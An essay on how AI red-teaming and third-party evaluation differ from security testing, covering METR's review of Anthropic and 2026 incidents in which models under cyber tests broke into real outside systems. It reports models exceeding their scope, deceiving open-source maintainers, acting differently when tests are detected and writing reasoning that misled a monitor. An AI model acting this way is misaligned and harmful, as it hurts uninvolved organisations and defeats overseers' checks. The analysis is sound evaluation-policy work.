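A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White repeated the argument about competitors, accepted that the redactions made verification hard, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that some material shouldn't be published but pointed out that Anthropic could show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

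Byrne has the better argument. The danger of helping competitors justifies keeping a document from competitors, but a few legislators could still read it in a closed room. Committees do leak, and Anthropic may fear that other countries' parliaments would ask next, but those concerns justify strict conditions more than a refusal.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has a broader objection to relying on trusted readers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against known rules, but an evaluator of frontier AI often has to decide what counts as good evidence. Other researchers can't improve on that decision if they can't see what it was based on. The case for transparency seems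 right for methods and most results, but less convincing for the details of how to train a stronger model, which few people need in order to argue about risk.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could be a real check even with full access, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

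METR's published work is evidence that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97, which outsiders wouldn't otherwise have known. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

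In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has criticized the company's evidence and reasoning but hasn't yet had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wanted to keep using was too dangerous. After an earlier review in 2025, METR said its practices at the time wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. Evaluators have more access now, but Anthropic can still refuse a request, redact the evidence and decide whether to invite them back.

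## Where AI red-teaming differs from security testing

The security industry's history is a good guide to AI red-teaming only if the two trades are similar enough. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized form of cyber red-teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices and can adapt to AI too.

In one literature review, the cybersecurity papers left out AI components, and the AI papers neglected the surrounding software. None of the AI papers described scanning the rest of the system, analyzing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. A real attacker will use whichever part is weakest, so a team from either field could miss the easiest way in.

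Sinha and colleagues also want AI testers to adopt the security industry's procedures for reporting a flaw to everyone it affects. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

According to Sinha and colleagues, the opposing view is that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software. Its supporters want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate bounties with their own rules. They worry that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". Three of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT, so they know the security industry's procedures well and may be inclined to favor them.

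The model in an AI product needs to be tested together with the software around it. An online shop's assistant may obey a hidden instruction to issue a refund, however carefully its developer trained it, but the shop loses money only if its refund software then pays out without verifying the request.

How much red-teaming a frontier model differs from security testing depends on the test. Trying to steal a model or get past the software that monitors it is ordinary security work. Measuring whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is different, because nobody is attacking the developer's systems and a security tester can't judge the model's answers. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting virologists for this. But if the virologist makes most of the important judgments, calling the work a branch of cybersecurity doesn't help much.

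### When the tested model leaves the scope

When an AI agent is tested, the agent itself can stray outside the agreed scope, whereas in a penetration test of a retailer's till, only the tester can. Between July and September 2026, four developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Who ran the test or supplied its environment | Whose models | Internet access | What happened | Disclosed |
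|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's | Models got around the controls meant to isolate them | Break-ins at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in OpenAI's own research systems | July 21 |
| Irregular | Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | Open by mistake | Break-ins at several outside organizations | July 30 to September 18 |
| AISI | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Open on purpose | 19 unauthorized actions, no known harm | August 4 |

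OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in as internal, so no contractor was to blame there. Irregular, a startup that measures models' skill at cyberattacks, was the outside contractor in the cases that affected all four developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the company's cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment gave them access. Meta blamed an error by Irregular, according to CTV News.

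In one scenario, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. Models from several developers attacked the real site.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats these cases as one supplier's mistake, and therefore as a problem more of supplier management than of what models can do. The break-ins probably wouldn't have happened without the mistake. But Anthropic's incidents came from several scenarios, and its models reacted differently to real systems. One realized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realized the same thing, but carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

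The case that most concerns Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and then got into a security company's database. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its view. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model generally kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It also regrets making strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

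Properly sealing the test environment would not have prevented the incident at AISI, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code.

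According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents broke the rules, because they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed.

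These causes partly support the view of Sinha and colleagues that AI testers should adopt formal rules of engagement. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions. Under these conditions, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run live. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, made similar changes, and could resume most of its evaluations by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The US government also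 published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), and penetration testers would find much of this familiar.

But rules don't bind a model as they do a human tester, who may lose a job or face prosecution for ignoring them, since a client's permission never covers a stranger's computers. The nearest security parallel is attack code that does more than the tester expected, a known risk in the early days of penetration testing. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, but that judgment looks out of date after the 2026 incidents.

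The incidents may make checkbox tests more likely. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That is sensible for now, but Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. Tests without internet access are also easier to supervise, so a buyer who wants an undemanding test can now justify the request by citing supervision.

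### Weaknesses with no patch

Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can fool the software that classifies it, but they have made little progress in preventing this. Computer security has a few similar problems. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that can expose data to unauthorized programs, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to direct traffic to one another, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace.

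Sinha and colleagues recommend handling AI's weaknesses as the security industry handles similar ones, by blocking known attacks, making new attacks harder to develop and adding other layers of defense. Testers should record the general weakness separately from each attack that uses it. Otherwise a client could block one jailbreak and mark the whole problem as solved.

This difference makes checkbox testing more likely. After a retailer replaces a default password, a strict tester can honestly report that the problem is gone. But a strict tester will nearly always find some way to make an AI assistant misbehave, so a supplier whose customer demands a report with no open findings may need a weak tester to get one. Customers could avoid this by asking instead how often attacks succeeded and what damage they could do.

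### Results that are harder to prove

A tester who copies card data out of a retailer's network has proved that the network is insecure. Breaking into a practice network likewise proves that a model can carry out that attack. Other dangers are harder to demonstrate. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have to use substitutes for the real task, so a developer that dislikes a worrying result can object, sometimes correctly, that the questions were too easy or that real laboratory work is harder.

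A tendency to misbehave is harder still to establish, because it depends on circumstances that testers have to guess in advance. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. Anthropic later built a simulation of the incident, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave just as badly on real systems, or only when they can tell that nothing is at stake.

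AI red-teaming is most like vetting an employee for a sensitive job. A clean record and good references are reasons for trust, but the employee may still behave differently when given access to the payroll.

A model may recognize that it is being tested, as an employee knows when they are being interviewed. Some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is running on an analyst's isolated machine. Testers worry about similar behavior in models, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

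In the Irregular cases, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. This poses a similar problem for testers, because a model's behavior may depend on how it interprets its surroundings. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the incident, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

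Both problems encourage checkbox tests. An artificial test is cheap and may produce a reassuring score even if nobody cheats. A realistic test takes more work, and if it reveals something alarming, the buyer can dispute the finding more easily than a retailer could after its card data was stolen.

### A market with few buyers

Thousands of companies buy penetration tests, so a testing firm can usually risk offending one of them. A few developers buy most evaluations of frontier models, and even evaluators who charge nothing depend on those developers for access. The nearest parallel in security is @stake, which dismissed Dan Geer after he criticized its client Microsoft.

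Having so few buyers makes an accidental checkbox test less likely. The developers have experts who can recognize poor work, and they hear about mistakes quickly. For example, Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. But it also makes a deliberate checkbox test easier to arrange, because developers could hear just as quickly that a tester is difficult to work with.

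The public learned of the incidents much more slowly. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google confirmed its case on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular notified the developers. Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". A penetration tester would normally keep a client's name confidential too, but if that client is a retailer, other retailers don't usually need to know that its test went wrong. In this case, anyone deciding how far to trust outside evaluations had good reason to want a full list of the affected clients.

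The same contractor's mistake also affected four competing developers. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticized the companies for failing to design their test environments securely. The schedule would also have made problems harder to catch. Irregular says its tests involve at least thousands of simulations and typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In Anthropic's incidents, a single run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody could read thousands of records of runs that long before the deadline, so both sides would have had to rely mostly on software to notice problems. A buyer who insists on such a schedule may get a superficial test even from a tester who wants to be thorough.

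### Harm to people outside the contract

Banks that bear the cost of a shop's lost card numbers can require the shop to test its systems. The organizations that the models broke into had no such power over the developers or Irregular. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that the people most affected by frontier AI systems have little ability to examine or challenge them.

Google contacted the organizations Gemini had entered but judged it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). When The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action, none answered. If victims can't easily sue and may never hear what happened, neither the buyer nor the seller of a test bears its full consequences, which makes checkbox testing more likely.

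Publicity partly counters this. The disclosures embarrassed the developers, and the pauses in testing delayed them. But a failure embarrasses a developer only if somebody finds it, and serious failures may be too rare to show which testers are careless.

Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and would need about 70,000 simulations for a 95% chance. The average is misleading, though, because Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs once Anthropic recreated the right conditions. A skilled tester would look for those conditions instead of repeating the same test. But if a skilled tester and a careless one both find nothing, the client gets the same reassuring report from each.

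Ordinary break-ins happen often enough for the security industry to learn something about its tests from them. A catastrophe that a frontier AI evaluation failed to predict might be the first of its kind. The closest security parallel is an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, which is so rare that a grid operator can't judge its testers by waiting for one. Similarly, a poor AI evaluator could stay in business for years without an obvious failure, which makes checkbox testing more likely.

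Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include reporting incidents to the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary, and a company can report only what it has noticed. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and nobody found it until August. Anthropic found the other three after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records. Irregular hadn't known about them, and neither had the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach.
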